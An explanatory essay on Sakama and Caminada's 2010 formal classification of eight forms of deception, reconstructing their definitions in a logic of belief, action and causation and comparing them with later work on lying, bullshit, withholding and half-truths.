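# Sakama and Caminada's "The Many Faces of Deception": a formal classification of deception

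## Where the classification was published and what problem it addresses

*The Many Faces of Deception* is a 2010 paper by the computer scientists Chiaki Sakama and Martin Caminada. It defines eight forms of deception in a formal logic of action and belief, and discusses how they relate to lying. It starts from an informal list that the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan published in 1977. Deception here means an act or omission that succeeds in giving someone a false belief. Some authors also count acts that make a person lose a true belief or keep them from getting one. Philosophers have long disagreed about how deceiving differs from lying, bluffing or keeping quiet. Sakama and Caminada wanted definitions precise enough to support proofs. They had software agents in mind, which are programs that act and exchange messages on someone's behalf.

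### The conference and the paper's later fate

Sakama and Caminada presented "The Many Faces of Deception" at Thirty Years of Nonmonotonic Reasoning (NonMon@30), a conference in Lexington, Kentucky, from 22 to 25 October 2010. Sakama was a professor at Wakayama University in Japan, and Caminada had written on dishonesty at the University of Luxembourg the year before. The conference marked the anniversary of a 1980 issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on nonmonotonic logics, which are used to draw conclusions that later information can overturn. Caminada had already connected deception to this kind of reasoning by arguing that some deception works only on people who reason in this way.

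Wakayama University's *SAKAMA Chiaki* (2025) lists the paper as a refereed contribution to the conference proceedings and gives no reprint. Marek (2010), in *Final call for papers*, allowed contributors fifteen pages and promised them online proceedings, with a printed book for the invited speakers. Sakama sat on the programme committee, but neither Sakama nor Caminada was listed as an invited speaker. The book came out in 2011, and Truszczynski (2011), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning. Essays Celebrating its 30th Anniversary*, described its chapters as roughly matching the invited talks. The conference's chairs also edited a special track of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The deception paper does not seem to have appeared there either, since the track's six papers dealt with logic programming, description logics, belief change and argumentation, according to JAIR's *Nonmonotonic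 Reasoning*.

A search today finds no open copy of the paper. The best guide to its content is a short summary in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), a longer journal paper on lying and related acts. The summary names the logic and gives the number of forms but omits the eight definitions, so any formula for one of them is a reconstruction.

### The sincerity assumption

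Computer scientists wanted a definition of deception partly because of how they had set up communication between programs. In the theory of speech acts, which the philosopher John Searle helped to found, someone who asserts a sentence commits to believing it. Designers built this rule into agent communication languages, which fix what messages mean so that programs from different makers can understand one another. In Arcol, a language closely tied to the standard published by FIPA, a standards body, agents were allowed to assert only what they believed and could assume that all other agents did the same.

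Assuming that senders are sincere lets a receiver draw conclusions from what they say. If a selling agent reports that another bidder has offered 90 euros, the buying agent can conclude that the seller believes this and, if it considers the seller well informed, that the bid exists. But a seller has an obvious reason to make up a bid. Munindar Singh pointed out this problem in 1998, in a passage that Sakama and colleagues quote. He wrote that nobody can use Arcol where sincerity is in doubt, for example "in electronic commerce or, broadly, in negotiation of any kind", which were among the main uses people wanted software agents for.

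Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein had shown in 1991 how an agent can gain by lying when it negotiates over a shared plan, and economists already had game-theoretic models of lying. In the view of Sakama and colleagues, though, the game theorists were studying what lying and deception do in a strategic setting rather than what they are. To analyze a game, it is often enough to label one move "false report" and work out when it benefits the agent. But a designer needs to know which acts belong in which category in order to forbid deception while allowing an agent to keep its reserve price private, or to decide how far to trust an agent after catching it in a misleading but true statement.

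Sakama and colleagues add their own reasons for studying deception. Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation, calls for deceptive answers. A care robot might have reason not to tell a patient everything. Anyone judging whether a dishonest act was justified must first establish that one took place.

### Belief and possible worlds

An insincere speaker says one thing and believes another, so a formal definition has to distinguish statement from belief. Ordinary propositional logic deals only with sentences that are true or false, and cannot express that someone believes a sentence. Modal logic adds operators that can. The most important one here is the belief operator B, where B_a p means "agent a believes p".

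Logicians explain the belief operator B_a using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and some of these worlds are compatible with everything agent a believes. B_a p is true when p holds in all of those compatible worlds.

Suppose a shop is closed and it is raining. Anna assumes the shop is open and has not looked out of the window. Two worlds are compatible with her beliefs. The shop is open in both, so she wrongly believes that it is open. It rains in only one, so she believes neither that it is raining nor that it is dry. The real world is not one of these two worlds. In this model, that is all it means to have a false belief, and to deceive Anna is to bring her into such a state. Making her lose a true belief is different, because it adds worlds where that belief is false but need not remove the real one.

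The example also shows why the position of the negation sign matters. ¬B_a p means that a does not believe p, which is Anna's position on the rain. B_a ¬p means that a believes p to be false. Someone who asserts p while believing it false may be lying, while someone who asserts it with no view either way is closer to bluffing.

Sakama and colleagues adopt a standard set of axioms for belief, which logicians call KD45. One of them makes beliefs consistent: no agent believes a contradiction, so B_a p rules out B_a ¬p. In terms of worlds, at least one world is always compatible with what the agent believes. Two more give agents insight into their own minds:

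- If a believes p, then a believes that a believes p (B_a p ⊃ B_a B_a p).
- If a does not believe p, then a believes that a does not believe p (¬B_a p ⊃ B_a ¬B_a p).

The sign ⊃ means "if … then". No axiom requires beliefs to be true, and a theory of deception must allow for false beliefs.

These idealizations exclude some real cases. Consistency rules out the kind of self-deception in which a person believes something and its opposite at once. Introspection rules out the salesman who is no longer sure whether he believes his own pitch. The possible-worlds approach also makes every agent believe all the logical consequences of its beliefs, a problem known as logical omniscience. Sakama and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic but don't pursue it further. This is a real loss for the study of deception, and I would guess a larger one than for most uses of the logic, since many frauds depend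 on a victim who has all the facts but fails to put them together.

### "Deceive" as a success verb

Lying depends on what the speaker says, believes and intends, so a logic with operators for belief and intention can already express much about it. Suppose a seller tells a buyer that a car has never been in a crash, believing that it has, and intends the buyer to believe the claim. The seller has lied, even if the buyer has seen the repair bill and doesn't believe the claim, or the seller has mixed up two cars and the claim happens to be true.

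The philosopher James Mahon, whom Sakama and colleagues follow on this point, calls "deceive" a success or achievement verb. Like "persuade" or "cure", it applies only when the act has had its effect on another person. A seller who tries to fool a buyer and fails has only attempted deception.

It might seem that one could take the definition of a lie and add that the hearer ends up believing it. Barry O'Neill did something of this sort in 2003. On his definition a deceives b about p when a intends b to believe p, a believes p to be false, and b believes p:

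I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_b p

Here I_a is an operator for what a intends, and ∧ means "and". However, the three conditions can all hold without being connected. Suppose the buyer's brother has already convinced the buyer that the car is sound. The seller is pleased that the buyer thinks so, but has not yet said or done anything. This satisfies the formula, so it counts as deception, which Sakama and colleagues call "rather odd".

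Babak Firozabadi, Yao-Hua Tan and Ronald Lee had come closer in 1999, in work on fraud in trade procedures. They required that a *bring it about* that b believes p, while a either believes p to be false or has no belief that it is true. This includes the deceiver's agency in the definition and deals with the case of the brother. Sakama and colleagues still object that the definition does not specify how a gets b to believe p, so it does not distinguish between a lie, a forged document and a well-timed silence. To distinguish them, a definition has to specify the act or omission that caused the belief, as well as the deceiver's state of mind. Sakama and Caminada therefore used a logic of action and belief from the philosopher Ingmar Pörn.

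### Caminada's three kinds of dishonesty

Caminada had made a first attempt at sorting dishonest acts a year earlier, in a workshop paper of 2009. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, distinguished three classes and gave formulas for two of them. A lie is the utterance of something the speaker knows to be false:

utters_A(p) ∧ K_A(¬p)

The operator K stands for knowledge, and what someone knows is true. Read strictly, the formula doesn't cover the seller who mixed up the cars, because that seller's statement was true. It also leaves out the intention to be believed. Caminada knew of more elaborate definitions but thought the simple one was good enough for the purpose. The later work with Sakama and Herzig uses belief instead of knowledge.

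The second class is bullshit, a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for talk that has no relation to the truth as the speaker sees it. The speaker asserts p while knowing neither p nor its negation:

utters_A(p) ∧ ¬K_A(p) ∧ ¬K_A(¬p)

The two classes involve different motives. A liar wants the hearer to believe p in particular. A bullshitter mostly wants to look knowledgeable, and might have done so equally well by asserting the opposite of p. Caminada gives the example of a financial adviser who earns commission and so has a reason to lie about certain products or, more likely, to mislead clients in subtler ways. Paying the adviser by the hour removes that reason but creates a reason to bullshit, because expertise is hard to acquire, clients cannot easily check it, and the adviser can earn the same fee by merely sounding expert. Changing the payment rules may therefore only replace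 one kind of dishonesty with another.

Caminada called the third class deception, in a much narrower sense than the one above. It means giving the hearer correct information from which they will probably draw a wrong conclusion. Suppose you want a friend to visit for the weekend, so you tell them, truthfully, that the newspaper predicts good weather. You know, but don't mention, that the newspaper's forecasts are notoriously bad and that the far more reliable television forecast is for rain. In later papers the authors call this a half-truth, which is a better name, since lies and bullshit can deceive people too.

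### How true statements mislead

Caminada explains the third class with a standard example from nonmonotonic reasoning. Someone who knows that Tweety is a penguin tells you that Tweety is a bird, and you conclude that Tweety can fly.

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that new premises can add conclusions but never remove any. If "Tweety flies" followed from "Tweety is a bird", it would still follow after you learned that Tweety is a penguin. Because some birds do not fly, a strictly classical reasoner with true background beliefs would not conclude that Tweety flies just from learning that Tweety is a bird. If someone withheld the fact that Tweety is a penguin, that reasoner would not know whether Tweety flies, but would not be led into a false belief.

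People reason with defaults, which are rules such as "birds fly, unless there is a sign to the contrary". A hearer who is told only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, and retracts that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. If a speaker withholds that fact, the hearer is left with a false belief. Caminada contrasts this nonmonotonic reasoning with classical reasoning, where withholding information results in missing inferences rather than wrong ones.

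He slightly overstates the point when he adds that classical logic makes such deception impossible. A hearer who falsely believes that *all* birds fly will reach the wrong conclusion about Tweety using only classical logic. Default reasoning explains how a true statement can mislead a hearer who reasoned sensibly and had no false beliefs to begin with.

The paper's other example concerns an invented bank, Hortis, and uses arguments that attack one another instead of rules. Alex thinks Hortis is close to bankruptcy because of its investments in mortgage-backed securities. Bob agrees, but he knows two things Alex doesn't. The finance minister has promised that the state will rescue the bank, which counts against Alex's argument, and the bank's debts are too large even for the state, which counts against the minister's promise. Bob can change Alex's mind by telling him about the promise without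 mentioning the size of the debts. Alex can't answer this new argument, so he abandons his view. Bob has used a true statement to lead Alex to a conclusion that Bob considers wrong.

Caminada's three classes all involve making a statement, so they exclude a person who notices a misunderstanding and silently lets it stand. They also have no separate category for making someone give up a true belief without acquiring a false one. Chisholm and Feehan's list covers both cases, and Sakama and Caminada set out to formalize that list in 2010.

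## The eight forms of deception and the logic that defines them

Chisholm and Feehan sorted deceptions into eight forms by what happens to the victim's beliefs and by the deceiver's part in it. In positive deception, the victim comes to believe a false sentence p, or goes on believing it. In negative deception, the victim loses the true belief that p is false, or never gains it. The deceiver may contribute causally to any of these four outcomes, which is deception by commission, or may let it happen, which is deception by omission.

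### One gearbox, eight deceptions

Suppose a used car has a worn gearbox, the seller knows this, and p is the sentence "the gearbox is sound".

The seller can produce all four outcomes by acting. The seller tells a buyer who has no opinion that the gearbox is sound, and the buyer believes it. A second buyer already believes it because of a misleading advertisement, but notices a whine on the test drive. The seller blames the tyres, and the buyer keeps the belief. Chisholm and Feehan's test for this kind of case is whether the victim would have given up the belief if the deceiver had not acted. A third buyer has learned from a mechanic that the gearbox is worn. The seller says the mechanic must have looked at a different car, and the buyer no longer knows what to think. A fourth buyer has no opinion and is about to open the glovebox, which contains a garage's report on the gearbox. The seller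 takes the report before the buyer can see it.

The seller can also stand by while the same things happen. A buyer with no opinion overhears another customer say that the gearbox is new, and the seller does not correct the remark. A buyer who trusted the advertisement says he is glad to find a sound gearbox, and the seller says nothing. A buyer who once read the garage's report begins to confuse the car with another one on the lot, and the seller does not remind him. A buyer never asks about the gearbox, and the seller leaves the report in the desk.

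Pocketing the report actively keeps the buyer uninformed, while leaving it in the desk does so passively. Icard (2019), in *Lying, Deception and Strategic Omission*, follows the philosophers Thomas Carson and Jennifer Lackey in calling the first concealing and the second withholding.

### Bringing about and letting happen

To formalize the list, Sakama and Caminada needed an operator for action. In Pörn's logic, E_a p means that agent a brings it about that p. The operator describes only the result of an action, so "The seller brings it about that the car is red" is true whether the seller used a brush or a spray gun.

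Pörn built this operator from two simpler ones. Together they require that a's action ensures p, and that p might not have been true without that action. A seller who paints a blue car red meets both conditions, but one who repaints a red car the same red fails the second, because the car would have been red anyway.

Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, give the main principles of such a logic:

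- **Success:** E_a p ⊃ p. Whatever an agent brings about is the case.
- **Aggregation:** (E_a p ∧ E_a q) ⊃ E_a (p ∧ q). An agent who brings about two things brings about both together.
- **Equivalents:** if p and q are logically equivalent, then so are E_a p and E_a q. The wording of a result makes no difference.
- **No agency over logical truths:** nobody brings it about that the car is either red or not red.

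The logic does not allow the step from E_a (p ∧ q) to E_a p. By painting the car red, the seller brings it about that the car has four wheels and is red, since it would not have been both without the painting. But the seller does not bring it about that the car has four wheels, since it would have had them anyway.

Letting something happen is harder to express. The obvious formula, p ∧ ¬E_a ¬p, is too weak. It means that p is true and a does not bring it about that p is false. By the success principle, nobody can bring it about that p is false while p is true, so the second half adds nothing. Under this formula, everyone lets p happen whenever p is true, even people who know nothing about p.

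A usable formula has to specify the act the deceiver left out. Let w be "the buyer receives a warning about the gearbox". Then ¬E_a w means that the seller does not bring it about that the buyer receives a warning. The formula must still connect this omission with the buyer's belief.

### The causal operator

Sakama and Caminada expressed that connection with an operator from a 1986 thesis by the logician Gabriel Sandu. The formula p ⇒ q means that q is a consequence of p. It obeys the axiom (p ⇒ q) ⊃ (p ∧ q), so it is true only if p and q are both true. The ordinary "if … then" of logic is weaker, because it makes "If the seller lies, the buyer believes the lie" true of every seller who does not lie.

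To evaluate p ⇒ q at a possible world, one selects a set of worlds that depends on the given world and checks whether q is true in all the selected worlds where p is true. Sakama and colleagues use the operator in their 2014 paper to define deception by lying:

LIE_ab(p) ⇒ B_b p

The formula holds when a lies to b about p and b believes p as a result. It does not require p to be false. A seller who meant to lie but mixed up two cars, and so told the truth by accident, would satisfy it if the buyer believed the claim. Yet the same paper describes deception as causing a false belief, so a formula for Chisholm and Feehan's forms should include ¬p as a separate condition.

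The formulas in the table are reconstructions from the informal list and these operators. The deceiver is a and the victim is b. The sentence d describes something that a brings about, such as "b hears that the gearbox is sound", and w describes a warning that a does not give. Every form also requires ¬p.

| Outcome for the victim | Belief just before | Commission: a contributes causally | Omission: a lets it happen |
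| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquires the false belief | ¬B_b p | E_a d ⇒ B_b p | ¬E_a w ⇒ B_b p |
| Continues in the false belief | B_b p | E_a d ⇒ B_b p | ¬E_a w ⇒ B_b p |
| Loses the true belief | B_b ¬p | E_a d ⇒ ¬B_b ¬p | ¬E_a w ⇒ ¬B_b ¬p |
| Never gains the true belief | ¬B_b ¬p | E_a d ⇒ ¬B_b ¬p | ¬E_a w ⇒ ¬B_b ¬p |

The earlier belief needs its own column because the operators cannot express time. Without it, acquiring a false belief and keeping one would have the same formula. Sakama and colleagues accept that a temporal or dynamic logic would be better suited to changes of belief.

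The table doesn't specify what the deceiver believes or intends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Chisholm and Feehan thought that people can deceive unintentionally. On their view, a seller who honestly misreads the garage's report can deceive a buyer. Many other philosophers, including Carson, say that such a seller only misleads. Adding B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p to the four positive forms reflects this second view by requiring that the deceiver believe p is false and intend the victim to believe p.

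### Some properties of the eight forms

Sakama and colleagues report that the 2010 paper examines the formal properties of the eight forms and how they relate to lying. Their summary lists no theorems, but several consequences follow from the reconstructed formulas.

Sandu's axiom makes each formula imply that the outcome has occurred, as a success verb requires. Commission and omission can occur together. A seller who praises the gearbox and leaves the report in the desk may deceive the buyer in both ways, if reading the report would have changed the buyer's mind.

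Because beliefs are consistent, a buyer who believes p does not believe ¬p. If the buyer believes the false claim p in every selected world where the seller acts, the buyer also lacks the true belief ¬p in all those worlds. So E_a d ⇒ B_b p implies E_a d ⇒ ¬B_b ¬p, and every positive deception is also a negative one. The reverse does not hold, since a buyer can lack the true belief without having the false one.

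This result is odd for the buyer who arrived with no opinion. The seller gave that buyer a false belief, but may not have kept them from the truth, because they might never have learned it anyway. Pörn's operator handles this case more naturally. E_a ¬B_b ¬p does not follow from E_a B_b p, for the same reason that painting a car does not make it have four wheels. Whether positive deception includes negative deception depends on whether "consequence" includes a but-for condition, and Sandu's axiom does not settle that.

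### Which forms need a lie

A lie can produce all four outcomes by commission. Sakama and colleagues describe how a lie makes the hearer acquire a false belief or continue in it. A lie can also undo a true belief. Suppose the buyer has heard from the mechanic that the gearbox is worn, then hears the seller insist that it is sound, trusts both equally, and becomes undecided. In the 2014 paper this would be a lie that fails to deceive, because the buyer does not believe the gearbox is sound, but on Chisholm and Feehan's list it is a successful negative deception. A lie told before the mechanic calls can likewise keep the buyer from believing the mechanic's report.

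None of the four commission forms requires a lie or even a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of packing a bag to seem to be leaving on holiday and wearing a police uniform without being a police officer. The seller of the car could fill the gearbox with thick oil to quiet it.

The omission forms do not require the deceiver to lie, though the deceiver may let someone else's lie mislead the victim. Because a lie requires a statement, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody can lie by omission. Silence can be a lie if people have agreed to use it as a signal, but it then counts as a statement, and the deception is by commission.

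Ordinary usage mostly fits this conclusion. In the experiments of *Lying by Omission*, almost no participants counted an omission as a lie when they had more freedom to describe it. Icard discusses other experiments, by Alex Wiegmann, Pascale Willemsen and colleagues, in which participants said that a speaker lied by changing the subject to avoid revealing something, but not that a speaker lied by leaving out a relevant part of the truth. Changing the subject involves saying something, which may explain the difference.

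### Why the formula needs causation

O'Neill's 2003 definition counts a false belief as deception even if the deceiver did nothing to cause it. Adding an act by the deceiver as another condition would not be enough, because a list of conditions joined by "and" cannot express that the act caused the belief. Suppose the buyer's brother has already convinced the buyer that the gearbox is sound, and the seller then tells the same lie, but the buyer pays no attention. The seller has lied and the buyer believes the gearbox is sound, but the lie did not cause the belief.

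Firozabadi, Tan and Lee did have an operator for it. They were defining fraud, in which an agent violates an obligation and deceives another agent into believing that it has fulfilled the obligation. They gave two formulas for the deception:

- B_a ¬p ∧ E_a B_b p, where a believes p to be false.
- ¬B_a p ∧ E_a B_b p, where a does not believe p to be true.

If beliefs are consistent, anyone who satisfies the formula with B_a ¬p also satisfies the one with ¬B_a p. Both formulas rule out the case of the brother, but E_a B_b p cannot express how a brings about b's belief in p. It also has no obvious way to describe a seller who merely does not correct a mistake.

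In 2001, Firozabadi and Andrew Jones added the means, writing E_a(Δ, B_b p) for "a makes b believe p by bringing it about that Δ", where Δ is the delivery of a document or a piece of information. They defined lying as this together with ¬B_a p. Sakama and colleagues object that a lie need not succeed, but the definition comes close to E_a d ⇒ B_b p as an account of deception by commission.

A standard treatment of counterfactuals selects the worlds most similar to the actual world, which creates a separate problem for the causal operator. If the seller spoke, the most similar world where the seller speaks is the actual world. Then p ⇒ q would be true whenever p and q were both true, and O'Neill's problem would return. The selection therefore has to include other worlds, such as ones where the seller speaks but the brother never did.

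A but-for condition can be too strict. In *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit*, Sergot (2021) uses a puzzle from a 1925 law article in which one person poisons a traveller's water, another punctures the container, and the traveller sets out and dies. The poison would have killed the traveller without the puncture, so the puncture fails the but-for test. Similarly, suppose the seller's business partner was ready to tell the buyer the same lie. The buyer would have believed p either way, but the seller, who told the lie, surely deceived them. Chisholm and Feehan's phrase "contributes causally" fits this case better than the but-for test.

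The formulas also count too many ways of causing a belief as deception. A seller who drugged the buyer into trusting the gearbox would satisfy E_a d ⇒ B_b p. Mahon's definition of deceiving excludes this case because it requires the deceiver to produce evidence on which the victim bases the belief. Adding this requirement to the reconstruction would mean restricting d to the production of evidence.

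### Is leaving someone ignorant deception?

Mahon also objects to the whole lower half of the table, arguing that negative deception may not be deception at all because it only makes or keeps people ignorant. Being ignorant of the capital of Estonia is different from mistakenly thinking it is Riga. A company that erased its clients' memories at their request would make them forget things without deceiving them. Chisholm and Feehan conceded that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception. The 2014 paper's description of deception as causing a false belief also supports Mahon's view.

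The best reply is that ignorance about one thing often comes from a false belief about another. The seller made the buyer doubt the mechanic by saying that the mechanic had examined a different car. That left the buyer with no opinion about the gearbox but a false belief about which car the mechanic had examined. Similarly, a buyer who finds the glovebox empty may assume by default that no garage has ever found a fault. In these cases the seller has deceived the buyer by Mahon's standard too, though about a different sentence.

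This reply does not cover every case. A buyer who never thinks about the gearbox may have no relevant false belief, and Mahon seems right that "deception" is the wrong word for that case. This is a minor problem for the classification, because the formulas distinguish B_b p from ¬B_b ¬p. Someone who agrees with Mahon can keep the four positive forms and call the others "keeping someone in the dark". The designer of an online marketplace might want to forbid both.

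### Which omissions count

The omission column has a harder problem, because its condition can count too many people as deceivers. The previous owner, the garage and a neighbour who had heard the gearbox whine could all have warned the buyer. If a warning from any one of them would have changed the buyer's mind, each can satisfy ¬E_a w ⇒ B_b p, but it would be strange to say that all of them deceived the buyer.

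One can require that the person was able to give the warning. Herzig and colleagues describe an operator for this, Can_a w, which the logician Dag Elgesem added to the logic of bringing about. This requirement excludes people who had no way of reaching the buyer, but it does not exclude the neighbour.

One can also require that the agent chose the omission. In logics of "seeing to it that", which are related to Pörn's, an agent refrains from an act by seeing to it that they do not do it. The counterpart in Pörn's notation is E_a ¬E_a w. This requirement helps to separate a seller who decides to keep quiet from one who has forgotten the report, although philosophers disagree about what makes an omission intentional. Shepherd, in *Causalism and Intentional Omission*, argues that two recent causal accounts, by Carolina Sartorio and Randolph Clarke, both fail. Even with this requirement, a spiteful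 neighbour who chooses to say nothing would still count as a deceiver.

The most promising answer uses a norm. Icard reports the view of the philosopher Don Fallis that withholding information leaves the hearer worse informed than they should be under Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation. The seller is discussing the car with the buyer and has to be reasonably informative, while the neighbour is not part of the conversation. Firozabadi, Tan and Lee already had an operator for obligation in their account of fraud. Writing it as O, one can require:

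O E_a w ∧ (¬E_a w ⇒ B_b p)

The seller should have warned the buyer but did not, so the buyer believes the gearbox is sound.

This makes deception by omission depend on what one person owes another. Sakama and colleagues wanted to establish whether dishonesty had occurred before asking whether it was justified, and including an obligation in the definition makes the two questions harder to separate. The problem may be manageable for software agents, because a marketplace can write down its disclosure rules and check whether an agent followed them.

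Legal scholars similarly dispute whether omissions are causes. In *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, Stark (2025) examines Andrew Simester's view that an omission can cause an outcome, and argues that the law needs a fuller explanation of why it should treat omissions as causes rather than as a separate ground of responsibility. Chisholm and Feehan's contrast between contributing causally and letting something happen seems closer to treating omissions as a separate ground. If so, the omission column should not use ⇒, although Sakama and colleagues used it in 2014 to define deception by withholding information.

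## Lying, bluffing and half-truths in the authors' later work

Sakama's 2015 and 2021 papers divide deception into lying, bluffing and truthful telling, based on what the speaker says and believes. The 2010 paper instead sorts deceptions by their effect on the victim and by whether the deceiver acts or lets something happen.

Its formulas survive in a review of the field. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reproduces all eight, so nobody has to rely on a reconstruction. They use an operator C, where C_ab p means that a communicates p to b:

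- **Commission:** (B_a ¬p ∧ C_ab p) → outcome
- **Omission:** (B_a ¬p ∧ ¬C_ab ¬p) → outcome

The outcome is one of E_a B_b p, F_a B_b p, E_a ¬B_b ¬p and F_a ¬B_b ¬p. F means that agent a lets something remain as it was. So the victim acquires the false belief in E_a B_b p and keeps it in F_a B_b p. The arrow presumably stands for the causal operator ⇒, since the authors later cite the 2010 paper for that operator's properties.

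These formulas are narrower than the reconstructed ones. In commission, a always tells b something that a believes to be false, which is a lie if one adds the intention I_a B_b p, as the paper allows. The scheme does not cover bluffs or misleading truths. The formulas also require only that a *believes* p to be false, not that p is false. Heidenreich checked them against a list of conditions taken from philosophers, which did not include the falsity of p, and found one condition missing from the formulas, that the deceiver must supply evidence for the false belief.

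### A logic of belief, intention and communication

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig later studied dishonesty from the speaker's side in "A Formal Account of Dishonesty". They finished the paper in November 2014, and it appeared in a 2015 issue of the *Logic Journal of the IGPL*. Their logic, BIC, has operators for belief (B), intention (I) and communication (C), which can be verbal or nonverbal.

BIC interprets all three operators in terms of possible worlds. Agents never intend a contradiction or communicate both p and ¬p to the same hearer. They are aware of what they intend and communicate, and they intend every communication, which rules out slips of the tongue.

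Communication is sincere when the speaker believes the sentence: C_ab p ∧ B_a p. Sakama and colleagues define four dishonest acts, and then use the causal operator to turn each into a successful deception:

| Act | Definition | Successful deception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lie, LIE_ab(p) | C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p | LIE_ab(p) ⇒ B_b p |
| Bullshit, BS_ab(p) | C_ab p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p | (BS_ab(p) ∧ I_a B_b p) ⇒ B_b p |
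| Withholding information, WI_ab(p) | ¬C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a ¬B_b p | WI_ab(p) ⇒ B_b ¬p |
| Half-truth, HT_ab(p, q) | C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a B_b p ∧ ¬B_a B_b q ∧ B_a B_b (p ⊃ q) ∧ B_a ¬q ∧ ¬C_ab ¬q ∧ I_a B_b q | HT_ab(p, q) ⇒ B_b q |

Bullshit may or may not be intended to convince. The adviser in Caminada's example, who is paid by the hour, may not care whether the client believes the advice, but a salesman on commission who praises a product he knows nothing about wants the customer to believe him. In the table, only bullshit intended to convince can become deception. Van Ditmarsch calls a similar act bluffing, and Sakama later adopted that word.

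### Which acts imply or exclude one another

A speaker who tells b that p, intending b to believe it, does exactly one of three things: communicates sincerely (believing p), lies (believing ¬p), or bullshits (believing neither).

Lying about p implies withholding ¬p, because someone who communicates p cannot communicate ¬p, and someone who intends the hearer to believe p also intends the hearer not to believe ¬p. A half-truth that leads to q likewise implies withholding ¬q. Bullshit does not imply withholding, because the bullshitter has no belief about the matter to withhold. Lies, bullshit and half-truths about the same sentence exclude one another, and neither a liar nor a bullshitter withholds the sentence they assert.

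In BIC, people can lie about their own beliefs but cannot bullshit about them, because they always know whether they believe something. Adding a lie to a sincere statement makes the whole statement a lie. Two bullshit statements can also combine into a lie. Suppose a consultant has no idea whether interest rates will fall or whether unemployment will fall, but is sure that they won't both fall. If the consultant predicts each fall separately, both predictions are bullshit. Predicting that both will fall is a lie if the consultant intends the client to believe it, because the consultant believes it is false.

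### The trouble with the half-truth formula

In the paper's example of a half-truth, John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent job. He expects her to conclude that he will have a stable income, and he doesn't mention that the company he works for is nearly bankrupt. In the formula, p is "John has a permanent job" and q is "John will have a stable income". John believes p and tells Mary so, but he believes that q is false and that Mary accepts "if p, then q".

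Under Sakama and colleagues' formula, combining two half-truths that lead to the same conclusion always produces another half-truth. They also say that it need not, because the hearer might not draw the conclusion from both statements together. That is sensible as a remark about people, but in classical logic anyone who believes p ⊃ q also believes (p ∧ r) ⊃ q, whatever r is, and all the other conditions carry over too.

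The conditional causes a second problem. If Mary learns that John's income will not be stable but still accepts "if p, then q", she has to conclude that he has no permanent job. A real person in her position would conclude that this permanent job is an exception.

An earlier version of the formula allowed for exceptions. Heidenreich quotes it from another 2010 paper by the three authors, where they called it deception. Sakama relabelled it a half-truth in a 2012 presentation. In that version, John believes that Mary accepts this conditional:

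(p ∧ ¬B_b ¬q) ⊃ q

Mary concludes q from p unless she believes q to be false. If she learns about the income, she can drop q and still believe in the job. This is much closer to the default reasoning Caminada used in 2009 to explain misleading truths. The later formula is simpler but lacks this default reasoning.

### The ranking and the perfect reasoner

Sakama and colleagues rank lying as the worst of the four acts, followed by bullshit, withholding information and half-truths. An agent should choose the mildest act that will achieve its goal, and should not lie, bullshit or withhold more than the goal requires.

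The moral part of this ranking is open to dispute. In *The morality of deception*, Lycan argues that no good argument shows that, other things being equal, plain lying is morally worse than deceiving by implicature, which is roughly how John misleads Mary. Lycan's argument does not affect the authors' practical reason for the ranking, that milder dishonesty brings less punishment if discovered.

Agents in BIC are logically omniscient, and the authors note that communication has a similar property, since whoever communicates a sentence communicates everything that follows from it. Suppose a seller hands over three hundred pages of service records which together entail that the gearbox is worn, and counts on the buyer not working this out. In BIC the seller has communicated that the gearbox is worn and so has withheld nothing, and a buyer who believes the records also believes that the gearbox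 is worn. BIC therefore can't represent the common practice of misleading someone by burying a fact in paperwork.

### Success and failure

Because "deceive" is a success verb, the formulas in the last column of the table add the hearer's belief and make it a consequence of the act. An attempt to deceive by lying fails when the lie occurs but the consequence does not:

LIE_ab(p) ∧ ¬(LIE_ab(p) ⇒ B_b p)

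This covers hearers who don't believe the lie and hearers who believe the sentence for an unrelated reason, like the buyer whose brother had already vouched for the car.

Sakama and colleagues write that deception succeeds when the hearer's beliefs come to match the speaker's intention, but their formula for withholding does not fit this description. A person who withholds p intends only that the hearer not believe p, whereas the deception formula requires the hearer to believe the opposite. A job applicant who keeps quiet about a criminal record may only want the employer to have no opinion on the matter. If the employer forms none, the applicant has achieved everything they intended without deceiving anyone. Heidenreich reports that the 2010 definition of withholding required the speaker to intend that the hearer believe the false sentence, so it did not have this mismatch.

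The change also shows how far the authors had moved from Chisholm and Feehan. All four successful deceptions in the table end with the hearer believing something, so the authors no longer include negative deception.

### Lies that turn out to be true

The seller who confused two cars, and so told the truth while trying to lie, counts as a deceiver under the formula for deception by lying, because the formula doesn't require the hearer's new belief to be false. The other three deception formulas also lack this requirement.

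The gap is wider for bullshit. A liar tells the truth only when he is mistaken about the facts, but a salesman who praises every gearbox without looking at any will be right about all the sound ones. Under the formula, he deceives each customer who believes him, even when the gearbox is sound.

For lying itself, it is reasonable not to require falsity. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, argues that all reasonable definitions of lying require an insincere statement. He mentions falsity only in a set of conditions that together are *sufficient* for a lie, which leaves room for definitions on which a true statement can be one. But he describes deception, roughly, as intentionally causing false beliefs. The missing condition ¬p therefore belongs in the definition of deception and not in that of a lie:

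¬p ∧ (LIE_ab(p) ⇒ B_b p)

One might object that the confused seller did deceive the buyer about something. The buyer now thinks that the seller believes the gearbox is sound, and that is false. Sakama and colleagues have a second definition of lying that is useful here. It replaces the intention that b believe p with the intention that b believe that a believes p:

C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b B_a p

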